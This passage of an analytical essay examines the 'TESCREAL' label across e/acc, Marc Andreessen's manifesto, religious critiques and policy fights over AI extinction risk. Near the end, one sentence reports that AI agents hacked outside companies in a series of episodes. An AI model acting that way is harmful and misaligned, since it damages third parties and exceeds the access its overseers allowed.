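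Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles. The culture site Studio Dirt found that many accounts with the tag belonged to well-connected people in Silicon Valley, but that many more belonged to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to be associated with men like them. Torres discussed the movement on *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The host, Paris Marx, thought that e/acc seemed designed for meme culture in a way that the older ideologies were not.

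### The evidence about Andreessen's profile

In a June 2023 Truthdig article, Torres quoted Andreessen's profile as "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". Torres gave no dates but used the past tense, which suggests that Andreessen had already removed "TESCREAList".

Later in the article, Torres writes that Andreessen had put a term for AI accelerationists next to "TESCREAList" in his profile. The profile text Torres quotes contains no such term, so Torres may have quoted only part of it, or Andreessen may have changed his profile more than once.

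This is second-hand evidence from one of the two people who coined the word, in an article that criticised Andreessen. Ethan Zuckerman also wrote in Prospect in January 2024 that Andreessen had "embraced" the term, but he did not say how he knew and may have been relying on Torres. Torres's report is still believable, because the profile was public and Andreessen's followers could easily have exposed an invented quotation. By December 2023, Torres was reporting that the profile included "e/acc".

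### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. It opens with "We are being lied to" and, according to VentureBeat's summary, argues that technology is the solution to most or all of the world's problems. Andreessen looks forward to a population of 50 billion people who settle other planets, a detail Fortune used in the headline of *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023). He also says that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

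Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of enemies that includes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should avoid a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He also names the ivory tower, whose experts he accuses of "playing God with everyone else's lives". Fortune (2023) remarked that this complaint should amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the previous two decades.

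In the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson called the manifesto a "perfect example" of the TESCREAL ideologies. They compared those ideologies to a single-minded faith whose followers treat doubters as enemies and accept beliefs without evidence. The manifesto's list of enemies fits the first part of that description. On the second, Marx pointed out that almost every line begins with "we believe".

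The manifesto matches the older, transhumanist part of the bundle well. Andreessen wants people to settle space and expects enormous benefits from AI, and in an earlier essay he had hoped that AI would "profoundly augment human intelligence". Torres compares the line about murder to the extropians' "proactionary principle", under which anyone deciding whether to build a technology must count the harm of not building it. Andreessen also shares the extropians' faith in free markets.

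It matches effective altruism and longtermism much less well. Existential risk is the central concept of longtermism, and Andreessen lists it as an enemy. Torres replies that Andreessen worries about existential risks as much as any longtermist does, but thinks the "decels" are the real danger because they threaten the future he wants. This stretches the term so far that it would also cover a trade unionist who fears that automation will ruin the future of the working class.

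Andreessen's line about murder is not obviously longtermist either. Zuckerman took it to mean that people who slow AI have the blood of future generations on their hands. But only someone who has lived can die a preventable death, so the line applies equally to a patient who dies next year for lack of a drug that AI might have discovered. Longtermists are distinctive in counting it as a loss when people never come to exist.

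Fortune described the manifesto as mainly a "political-economic tract" defending endless growth and libertarian capitalism. A reader who had never heard of the seven beliefs would understand most of it. Bhalla and Robinson could more safely have called it a perfect example of extropianism.

### Joke, agreement or signal

Andreessen may have put "TESCREAList" in his profile as a joke. People often weaken an insult by applying it to themselves, and the phrases around the word are lighthearted. The founders of e/acc joked in a similar way when they named their movement after the one they were mocking. If Andreessen was only joking, the profile shows that he had noticed the critique and wasn't embarrassed by it.

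Andreessen may also have meant the label sincerely. His essays show that he holds several of the beliefs, and if he had found the description absurd, he would probably have chosen a different joke. But Torres and Gebru also use the label to place him in the same movement as Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Andreessen regards proposals like Yudkowsky's as deadly. He is unlikely to have agreed with that grouping, or with the claim that the beliefs descend from eugenics. At most, he plausibly accepted the label's picture of the future.

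In the spring of 2023, the TESCREAL label was a poor signal to allies because the few people who knew it were mostly critics of Silicon Valley, the people they criticised, and readers of a handful of articles. "E/acc" was a far better signal. One of Studio Dirt's interviewees said that people who felt aligned with the movement strongly identified as "builders" or founders, and they could use the tag to show other founders whose side they were on. Andreessen's later use of "e/acc" fits this explanation.

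The very rich investor who took the label seems most likely to have been joking, but with some agreement behind the joke. That gives Gebru and Torres modest but useful support, because critics such as Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had complained that the bundle combined incompatible philosophies, yet he was willing to apply the name to himself. His opinions also matter to more people than they did in 2023. He became an adviser to Donald Trump in 2024, and in 2026 Trump appointed him to the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

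The profile can't show that these beliefs caused Andreessen to invest in AI. Marx pointed out that a venture capitalist has an obvious interest in start-ups being free to compete with Google and Microsoft, and Andreessen says regulation would prevent such competition. In the same conversation, Torres suggested that Elon Musk probably wanted to colonise space first and later found a "superficially plausible, moral justification" in longtermism. The same could be true of Andreessen, in which case the ideology would justify his investments without explaining why he began making them.

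Molly White, who writes critically about the technology industry, goes further in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed. She argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism are only a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses, and that either name gives people an easy way to brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders. White is as hostile to both movements as Torres is, but her argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the TESCREAL bundle drives the race to build AGI, because she treats the two philosophies as cover for impulses the industry already had.

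When Andreessen accepted the label in his profile, he could speak only for himself, not for AI safety researchers who reject acceleration and whom he counts among his enemies. Ozy Brennan, for one, called it dishonest to group Andreessen with Brennan's own community of rationalists and effective altruists.

### Why e/acc has no letter of its own

Torres considered adding e/acc to the acronym but decided against it because, in Torres's view, accelerationism and doomerism are both variants of the movement that the acronym already describes. The acronym has no D for "doomer" for the same reason. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres writes, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics would be about three feet from both.

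There is good evidence that e/acc grew out of the older movements. Verdon named his AI company Extropic, after the extropians' favourite word, "extropy". He has said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, and that e/acc and effective altruism "align on quite a few things". Followers of e/acc look forward to a "technocapital singularity".

Torres is also persuasive about the distant future. Verdon wants a bigger civilisation because it would use more energy, and longtermists want one because it could contain more happiness or other value, but both would expand into space. William MacAskill writes that if people's lives go well enough, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good". Verdon and a colleague call the loss of consciousness from the universe the worst possible outcome, so they don't seem to want energy consumption for its own sake.

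Verdon does claim one difference from transhumanism, which is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He means that he doesn't mind whether future minds are made of flesh or silicon. Torres answers that most transhumanists don't mind either, and quotes Nick Bostrom's view that permanently giving up the chance to transform human biology could be an existential catastrophe. Torres seems to understand transhumanism better than Verdon on this point.

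However, all of this concerns the movement's founders. The ordinary users Studio Dirt describes may like start-ups and dislike regulation without ever having thought about galaxies. Gebru and Torres's published definition covers anyone who appears to endorse one of the seven beliefs, and someone can put "e/acc" in a profile without endorsing any of them.

### What the label predicts about policy

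Some doomers agree with Torres that they have much in common with accelerationists. Rob Bensinger works at the institute Yudkowsky founded. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, he replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman at OpenAI, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

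These remarks suggest that a person the label covers will probably favour new technology in general, and may well be a libertarian about most of it. But Shear makes an exception for AGI, the technology the critique is about. Torres told Marx that the two camps disagree mainly over the role of government, since longtermists want the state to regulate AGI and accelerationists want it to keep out. A legislator voting on an AI bill therefore learns very little from hearing that a witness is a TESCREAList.

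Torres's map places AI ethics far from the other two because it compares visions of the future. A map of attitudes to regulation would place AI ethics and AI safety fairly close together, because people in both fields want governments to restrain AI companies, although they worry about different harms. Andreessen grouped them similarly when he included both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" in his list of enemies.

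Torres, who calls the two camps "equally dangerous", could reply that policy is the wrong test, since someone who dreads a posthuman future may not care much whether it arrives in ten years or in fifty. That reply works against a longtermist who wants a six-month pause, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely.

Yudkowsky's history shows that the shared beliefs do little to determine whether someone supports accelerating AI. When he founded his institute in 2000, it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Torres uses this to show, correctly, that doomers and accelerationists have a common origin. But Yudkowsky later switched sides while remaining, in Torres's account, a transhumanist who hopes for a future among the stars. His estimate of the danger changed,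 but the TESCREAL label applies to him either way.

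## Religious writers and the claim of a secular religion

Torres offers another explanation for how Yudkowsky and Andreessen can belong to one movement while regarding each other as menaces. In Torres's view, they are on opposite sides of a "clash of eschatologies", a dispute over how the world will end, within a single "secular religion". In a passage that Ozy Brennan quotes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres attributes this religion to "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" who missed the meaning, purpose and hope that faith gives other people. Some conservative Christians, who have little else in common with Torres, have since taken up the idea that the movement is a secular religion.

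### Heaven, Rapture and resurrection

Torres told Religion News Service that the movement promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens", meaning colonies in space. The singularity corresponds to the Rapture, when many evangelicals believe Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. An AI catastrophe resembles the final judgment. Cryonics, which freezes bodies in the hope of reviving them later, offers resurrection to people who die too soon.

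Torres added to the comparison in *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, on a podcast hosted by the journalist Gil Duran. Torres compared the movement's beliefs with dispensationalism, a nineteenth-century way of reading biblical prophecy in which a seven-year Tribulation precedes Christ's kingdom on earth. Longtermists speak of a "Time of Perils", the present period of unusually high existential risk, and expect a wonderful future if humanity survives it.

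Dispensationalism and longtermism are more alike in what they promise than in how they expect events to unfold. Dispensationalists mostly expect the Rapture to come before the Tribulation, whereas longtermists think the perils have begun and the singularity is still to come. More importantly, the ending of the biblical story is certain, but longtermists think humanity could fail permanently, which is why they spend money trying to prevent it.

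Some of the people Torres describes have made the comparison with religion themselves. Ben Goertzel wrote that merging with technology would fulfil "most of the promises of religions". Torres left an evangelical upbringing and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". That is good evidence about Torres, but nobody seems to have counted how many people building AGI lost a faith first. Peter Thiel, for example, still professes Christianity and lectures on the Antichrist.

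### How the idea reached Christian readers

Torres developed the critique largely in Truthdig, which advertises its "progressive perspective", but religious conservatives had already noticed that transhumanism and belief in the Singularity resemble Christianity. Long before the acronym existed, the magazine First Things published a point-by-point comparison, *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*. According to the article, believers expect both events at a specific moment, accept them on faith, and hope they will defeat death. *The Materialists’ Rapture*, also in First Things, presents transhumanism as a replacement for lost religious belief. Gebru and Torres gave religious conservatives a name for beliefs they already distrusted, and added effective altruism and longtermism to the group.

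The term reached religious readers partly through Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises Pope Leo XIV. Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?* reports that Benanti's essay on Peter Thiel appeared in the French journal Le Grand Continent and then in an Italian review for clergy. Benanti wrote that Silicon Valley's ideology had moved towards post-humanism, particularly through "the TESCREAL movement".

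Gene Veith, a Christian blogger, discussed that essay in *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (Patheos, 2026) and wrote about the acronym the next day. He looked it up on Wikipedia and gathered that a fear of human extinction tied the seven beliefs together. That description fits longtermism much better than extropianism. Veith called the doomers and accelerationists sects. He also found in the beliefs a soteriology, or doctrine of salvation, in which technologists save the world by their own efforts and so "take the place of God". He did not mention Gebru, Torres or eugenics.

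Two months later, in May 2026, the pope himself criticised transhumanism and posthumanism in his first encyclical. According to The Pillar's guide to the document, *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, his answer is that people fully realise their potential in Christ and the Church. Christianity Today published a sermon illustration, *AI’s Hopes and Dreams are Christianity Repackaged*, based on an article by the journalist Sigal Samuel.

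The critique also appealed to Christians on the left. Otis Moss III, senior pastor of Trinity United Church of Christ in Chicago, joined Torres on Duran's podcast and took up the complaints about race and exclusion that Veith had left out. He based them on the doctrine that God made every person in his own image, and asked what would happen to people who could not afford to become posthuman. He expected a new caste system, and compared the billionaires' plans to the Berlin Conference, at which European powers divided up Africa.

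Moss also pointed out that biblical apocalyptic literature was written against empire, and that the Book of Revelation is partly about Roman power. Silicon Valley's billionaires may borrow its imagery, but they are in the Romans' position of power, a difference that the comparison with Christianity can hide.

### Religion News Service and Greg Epstein

Hayden Royster's May 2026 article for Religion News Service is one of the fairest pieces of journalism about the label. He attributes the religious reading to Torres, explains the claim about eugenics, and gives substantial space to Brennan and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Few of the columnists in 2023 had quoted any critic. But Lazar and Brennan object mainly to how Torres groups people and tells their history. Neither tells Royster whether the people Torres groups together share a religion, and on that question he quotes only someone who agrees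 with Torres.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT who ministers to atheists and agnostics, covered the TESCREAL beliefs in his book *Tech Agnostic*. He told Royster that they amount to a religion more influential than most of the world's others. He compared the quarrels between the camps to skirmishes between denominations and said, "They really want to convert us all."

In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an essay adapted from the book, Epstein gives three main examples. The first is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In 2023 he announced its return and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

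Epstein's second example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence wants to have existed sooner, so it tortures everyone who heard about it and failed to help build it. Epstein calls this "AI hell". Yudkowsky eventually banned discussion of the thought experiment, saying it had psychologically damaged some readers. Epstein treats its believers as a larger community than Levandowski's church, but he doesn't show how many readers believed it, and people can find an idea frightening without organising their lives around it.

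The third is Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who told Epstein that he considers the resurrection of the dead and the singularity "the same thing". Because Cannon already had a religion, his example suggests that transhumanism can add to a traditional faith as well as replace one.

These examples show that people can worship AI, fear it as a god or fit it into an existing theology. They are much weaker evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. Epstein's more general explanation is that people evolved religious patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future, and that the technology industry repeats them because its members are anxious too. This is plausible, but it would apply to almost anyone with ambitious hopes.

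### "An ape of Catholicism"

In October 2026, the conservative Catholic magazine Crisis published Eric Sammons's introduction to the label, *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (2026). Sammons asks why Sam Altman and Dario Amodei work so hard to build systems that they warn could end the world. He answers "TESCREAL", and calls the movement a religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Two days before the article appeared, the magazine's podcast discussed the same subject in *The New AI Religion* (Crisis Magazine, 2026) and advertised Sammons's forthcoming Catholic guide to AI.

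Sammons keeps much of the original critique. He credits Gebru and Torres, accepts that the beliefs drive much of Silicon Valley's elite, and repeats the objection that longtermists let tiny reductions in future risk outweigh large benefits to people now. He acknowledges that most of the people given the label reject it as polemical, but replies that it fits their statements and actions. As his source for the warnings by AI leaders, he links to a public statement about extinction risk, which people can sign without being transhumanists.

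Sammons introduces the movement and describes its hopes for the future without the charges of eugenics and racism or Gebru's case for AI systems with a defined use, and makes a religious objection instead. He says most of the leading believers are materialists who expect no afterlife, so they want to build heaven on earth with technology as the saviour. He also objects that this future would no longer be fully centred on human beings.

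The word "ape" recalls an old Christian description of the devil as the ape of God, who imitates what he cannot equal. Sammons objects to the movement as a counterfeit of the true faith. Torres, who is not religious, thinks the resemblance to Christianity is itself a reason for suspicion. Both can use the comparison because it doesn't require a view on whether Christianity is true, and Sammons can accept it without adopting any of Torres's politics.

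### The scholars at The Immanent Frame

The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and secularism published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, began a series on religion and AI in the summer of 2026. The series was still running in October, when John Lardas Modern published *A worried song* (2026). J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who study religion at the University of Toronto, introduced the series in *Digital intervention*. They place AI in what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology", a much older tradition of hoping that machines will free people from the limits of the body.

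Scott and Klassen trace Silicon Valley's version to the Californian counterculture, including the *Whole Earth Catalogue* and the Esalen Institute, a spiritual retreat. Gebru and Torres instead propose a eugenic ancestry. An essay on the Oxford Martin School's website traces the word "transhuman" to an 1814 translation of Dante, in the passage where his body changes as he rises into heaven. All three histories could be partly true, but a reader who wants to fault a belief for its origins would first have to choose among them.

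In the same series, Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, discusses Gebru and Torres directly in *Beginning the intelligence age*, published by The Immanent Frame. She tries to make "secular religion" a useful term without making it an insult, calling it "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She says that scholars of religion soon learn that trying to rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals". She wants to know what makes a promised future attractive and what gives some people the authority to announce it.

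Van Geuns also argues that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so its influence is too widespread for a link to it alone to discredit AI. She finds a more useful connection in Francis Galton's 1904 proposal that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton wanted science to take over religion's authority in government and in people's choice of partners, and so speed humanity along the course it was already on.

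She finds a similar handover in the manifestos of AI executives. Altman describes the society that our parents and grandparents built as "scaffolding" for what comes next, and Amodei writes that AI will speed us towards a destination we already had. On her reading, they treat the writing and images of earlier generations as raw material for an intelligence that companies own and sell by subscription. But the pattern is common. Marxists also described the existing order as preparation for the next one, so its presence in Altman's prose does not connect him especially closely to eugenics.

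### What else would count as a religion?

These writers use "religion" in different senses. When Torres lists immortality, paradise and resurrection, he is judging beliefs by their resemblance to Christian ones. Transhumanism fits that standard well, but the charitable side of effective altruism does not. Many real religions would also fit it poorly, because the list follows Christianity so closely.

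Epstein is more interested in what beliefs do for people, such as making death less frightening and giving life a purpose. Far more movements would count as religions by that test. Communism offered its followers a purpose, a prophecy and a better world to come, and its factions fought over doctrine. Epstein's own humanism, with its chaplains and communities, would also qualify. As van Geuns explains it, Galton saw a religion as a source of authority over public and private life, which could include a political party or a school of economics.

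Broad definitions of religion cover so many respectable movements that calling something a religion is hardly an accusation. A stricter definition, requiring worship, rites or a congregation, could include Levandowski's church but would exclude most of the people Torres has in mind. The Protestant magazine Modern Reformation instead calls Silicon Valley's outlook "spirituality without religion".

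Brennan's reply in the Asterisk essay uses the broad definition. Atheists do not expect God or an afterlife to put things right, so since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933 they have looked for meaning, purpose and hope in improving this world. Brennan calls this "perfectly natural and not especially sinister". If working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". A religious humanist wrote the manifesto and many atheists signed it, so the boundary between religious and secular was already unclear then.

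This is a good answer to the suggestion that it is shameful for atheists to want purpose. It doesn't answer Torres's more serious worry that believers will think the end justifies any means. But a secular government can also think that, and many religions forbid it.

### Resemblance and truth

The comparison with religion can also tempt people to dismiss a forecast without examining it. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (2026), Sam Kahn discusses Elon Musk's remark that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first considered it as a forecast from a well-informed businessman, then decided that it "wasn't an economic prediction at all" and belonged with the biblical vision of the lion lying down with the lamb.

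Musk's remark is still an economic prediction, and anyone can check it in 2036. Kahn gives better reasons for doubt, which don't depend on the remark sounding like scripture. He sees no particular reason to think AI will abolish money, and he says that Musk is always selling something.

A resemblance to religion can reasonably make people trust believers less. If the members of a community would predict superintelligence by 2040 whatever the evidence, because the prediction comforts them, then their prediction is not evidence either way. Someone who had put the chance at one in five should keep it there, because lowering it to zero would treat the community's hopes as evidence against what they hope for.

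The comparison with religion also cannot settle the argument between doomers and accelerationists. Torres finds Christian themes in both groups' forecasts, but if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, either some people will survive or none will, so one of these outcomes must happen even if both resemble prophecies. The singularity rests on the claim that AI can speed up the design of better AI, which researchers can test by measuring how much faster they work with AI than without it.

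## Campaigns and policy disputes over extinction risk

Campaigners and lawmakers must decide what to do about AGI before anyone can know whose forecasts are right. Some campaigners teach the TESCREAL label as a reason to distrust the people building AGI. In the larger policy disputes, critics have usually attacked longtermism, effective altruism or "doomers" without using the acronym. In 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism too, but it wants faster AI development.

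### Teaching activists about the bundle

Truthout, a left-wing American news site, has a podcast for organisers called Movement Memos. In July 2023 its host, Kelly Hayes, interviewed Torres for *Bizarre and Dangerous Utopian Ideology Has Quietly Taken Hold of Tech World*. Hayes worried that longtermism had gained money and political influence while most activists knew nothing about it, which left them "sitting ducks". She repeated Gebru's comparison with Scientology in Hollywood, as a network that can decide whether a career succeeds.

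Hayes also asked how Torres had become a transhumanist, because organisers need to know why the ideas they oppose appeal to people. Torres said that Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had horrified them in about 2005. Kurzweil, a famous optimist, gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving the century. Torres thought it would be safer never to build the technologies Kurzweil described, as Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in Wired in 2000. Torres then came to believe that nobody could stop technology, and joined the transhumanists hoping to steer it.

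Organisers could learn more from Torres's story than from the list of seven beliefs. Torres stopped objecting because the technology seemed inevitable, so showing people how laws or protests have stopped other technologies might keep some of them from dropping their objections too.

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against the misuse of human genetic technology, reposted the episode. The claim about eugenics gave such groups a reason to care about the label even if they had no particular interest in AI.

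The project page of DAIR, Gebru's institute, has the paper, a 40-minute talk by Gebru, and links to ten articles and interviews, none of them by anyone who rejects the critique. One link leads to a Politico report about a cryptocurrency tycoon's gift to the Future of Life Institute, which Politico described as a nonprofit pushing for strict safety rules. DAIR's heading for it, "The Future of Life's $665 million TESCREAL donation", reflects DAIR's view of the donor's beliefs but omits that the money supports regulation of AI companies.

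Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* retells the paper for people who don't read academic journals. Visitors can move a slider between promises of paradise and predictions of doom, or select a person to see which movements and projects they have supported. The guide says early on that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. It also discusses at length harm that has already happened, including to Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour.

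The guide makes mistakes in simplifying the paper. It says Gebru and Torres named the bundle in 2024, a year after people began using the word. Its list of where the money went puts Elon Musk's company xAI beside a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy, although the note underneath explains that the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. Someone who read the list without the note would think effective altruists had funded Musk's company.

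Globaia ends with Gebru's call for well-scoped systems but doesn't ask readers to support a law or join a protest. Torres now hopes to influence politics more directly. A few days after the November 2026 midterm elections, Torres (2026) announced in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* that they were founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and thought that young progressives entering Congress would be open to hearing from it. The institute didn't yet have a name or website, and Torres was looking for funders.

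Torres thought that public debate was moving toward their view. Zines about the TESCREAL worldview had appeared in Seattle, and The New York Times had just published a profile of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It described his involvement in effective altruism and rationalism and his enthusiasm for Kurzweil's book as a student in 2007. Torres discussed the profile under their own heading, "NYT: Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". The profile is good evidence that several of the seven beliefs influenced Amodei, but because the heading was Torres's, it is weaker evidence that the label is catching on.

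The institute will also need to ask Congress for specific policies, such as regulating data centres, setting rules for testing or making companies liable for damage, because Congress can't legislate against an ideology. A new member who accepts everything Torres says about Amodei's beliefs would still have to choose between a pause, a licensing system and a ban.

### Other campaigns to stop AGI

PauseAI and Stop AI argue mainly that AGI could kill everyone, though both also mention other harms. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

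Torres and PauseAI both want AGI research to stop, but they disagree about what should happen afterwards. PauseAI would let the work resume if researchers solved the safety problem. Gebru thinks a system meant to do any task can never be adequately tested, and Torres thinks even a successful AGI would serve a future in which posthumans replace people.

The TESCREAL label is a poor guide to what people protesting over AI extinction risk believe. Wanting to survive is not one of the seven beliefs it covers, and someone can fear AGI without hoping to upload their mind or fill the galaxy with descendants. But many of PauseAI's supporters come from effective altruism or the rationalist community, so a campaigner who rejects people with those connections will lose some of those most willing to protest outside AI companies.

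### The pause letter

The first large policy dispute began in March 2023, the month the acronym started to circulate, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper on large language models that had led to Gebru's dismissal from Google.

Gebru and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply at the end of the month. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted companies to document their training data, disclose when content was machine-generated, and take responsibility for what their products did.

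The reply did not use the word TESCREAL. It called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harm AI systems do, a charge that became part of the later critique. But it attributed the race towards larger systems to decisions driven by profit, whereas Gebru and Torres's paper explains the same race much more by ideology.

Musk gave people good reason to suspect the signatories of the letter calling for a pause. As Globaia points out, he founded xAI about three months after signing it. A pause would have held back OpenAI while he organised a competitor. But thousands of other people also signed, and most of them were not planning to start an AI company. The case for a pause depended on whether anyone could control the next generation of systems, not on Musk's plans.

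### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government's AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, concentrated on the most advanced AI systems and on dangers such as loss of control and misuse by terrorists. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, called the summit a missed opportunity in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that a few large companies had a large part in it while workers and communities already affected by AI had little.

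The signatories of that letter objected to the guest list and the agenda. They did not mention TESCREAL or accuse anyone of wanting to become posthuman, and they did not need to know what Nick Bostrom had written to make their criticism. A government can respond to such an objection by inviting trade unions and adding a session on discrimination, but it cannot change the intellectual origins of longtermism.

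Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, tried to combine the two sets of concerns in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She gave present harm the importance that the summit had attached to catastrophe, without denying that catastrophe could happen.

Others were more interested in the money behind the warnings about extinction. The Canadian business publication The Logic headlined an article on the subject "Doom, Inc." The accusation in that headline is financial, so reporters can investigate it by following grants and salaries, whether or not the seven TESCREAL beliefs belong together.

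### California's SB 1047

The dispute over extinction risk came to a vote in California's legislature in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model had helped someone make, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on essential services.

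People from both AI safety and AI ethics supported the bill, though some opponents said it was the work of effective altruists and doomers. That description had some basis for one sponsor, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit with the Open Philanthropy grant. But another sponsor, the youth group Encode Justice, had started as a campaign against a ballot measure that would have let algorithms help decide who stays in jail before trial, a classic concern of AI ethics.

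Holding TESCREAL beliefs did not predict support for the bill. Musk backed it, and Anthropic said that, after amendments, its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Marc Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. Torres associates all four with the TESCREAL bundle.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. His reasoning partly resembled that of critics in AI ethics, who often say that regulators should look at how people use a system. He didn't cite the sponsors' philosophy as a reason for the veto.

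### Maréchal's warning to policymakers

The label is much more prominent in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal's September 2026 article about "the cult of AI" for Tech Policy Press. Maréchal admits that until 2025 she thought these ideas too absurd to be worth arguing with. She says she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power".

Maréchal thinks politicians and editors avoid the subject because it sounds bizarre. Junior policy staff then assume it can't be important, since nobody senior talks about it. She credits Gebru and Torres with the name, but says that some of her colleagues in civil society find the acronym "a turn-off" and that she is happy to use other terms. Adam Becker, for instance, writes of "the ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset".

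That concession suggests that the label has limited practical value. Maréchal most wants to persuade busy officials, and an acronym that needs a paragraph of explanation takes up time she would like to spend on her argument. Her argument also works under a different name, because it is mainly about power. She fears that billionaires will use AI to replace workers and weaken democracy, and her chief example is Musk, who can do both whether or not longtermist philosophy influences him.

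She is less careful about AGI, which she defines as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". AGI in this sense is easy to dismiss as hype, because hardly anyone could build it. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, which is a much lower standard. A system could meet it, and put millions of people out of work, without being conscious or knowing everything.

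*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic in October, made a related accusation. The headline and the line beneath it name effective altruism instead of the wider TESCREAL bundle, and say that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The magazine illustrated the article with a photograph of Eliezer Yudkowsky at a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters. A movement can provide excuses for an industry and also produce people who protest against it, but anyone who describes effective altruism as a justification for oligarchy has to explain why the movement's best-known ally was at that protest.

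### Four claims about extinction warnings

Critics in these disputes often conflate four claims: that the people warning about extinction have suspect motives, that the risk isn't real, that the warnings divert attention from present harm, and that the race to build AGI is itself dangerous. Someone can accept any one of these and reject most of the others. The claims also lead to different policies.

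Jaan Tallinn's case shows that examining people's motives does little to settle these disputes. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said at the United Nations in September 2026 that the direction of the AI industry left him "completely terrified". He also owned a stake in Anthropic and stood to make perhaps billions of dollars when it went public. In *P(doom)*, an opinion piece for Felix, Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) reports Tallinn's explanation that he invests because he is afraid, and is inclined to believe it.

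If Tallinn were instead lying about his fear, a legislator should ignore his testimony but would still have to consider evidence from other sources. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that AI agents had hacked outside companies in a series of episodes before that September, after which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all called for development to slow down. The hacks happened regardless of what the three men hoped to gain by calling for a slowdown.

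People who play down the danger also have financial interests. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both Huang's optimism and Tallinn's fear, and a legislator could not reach a conclusion either way.

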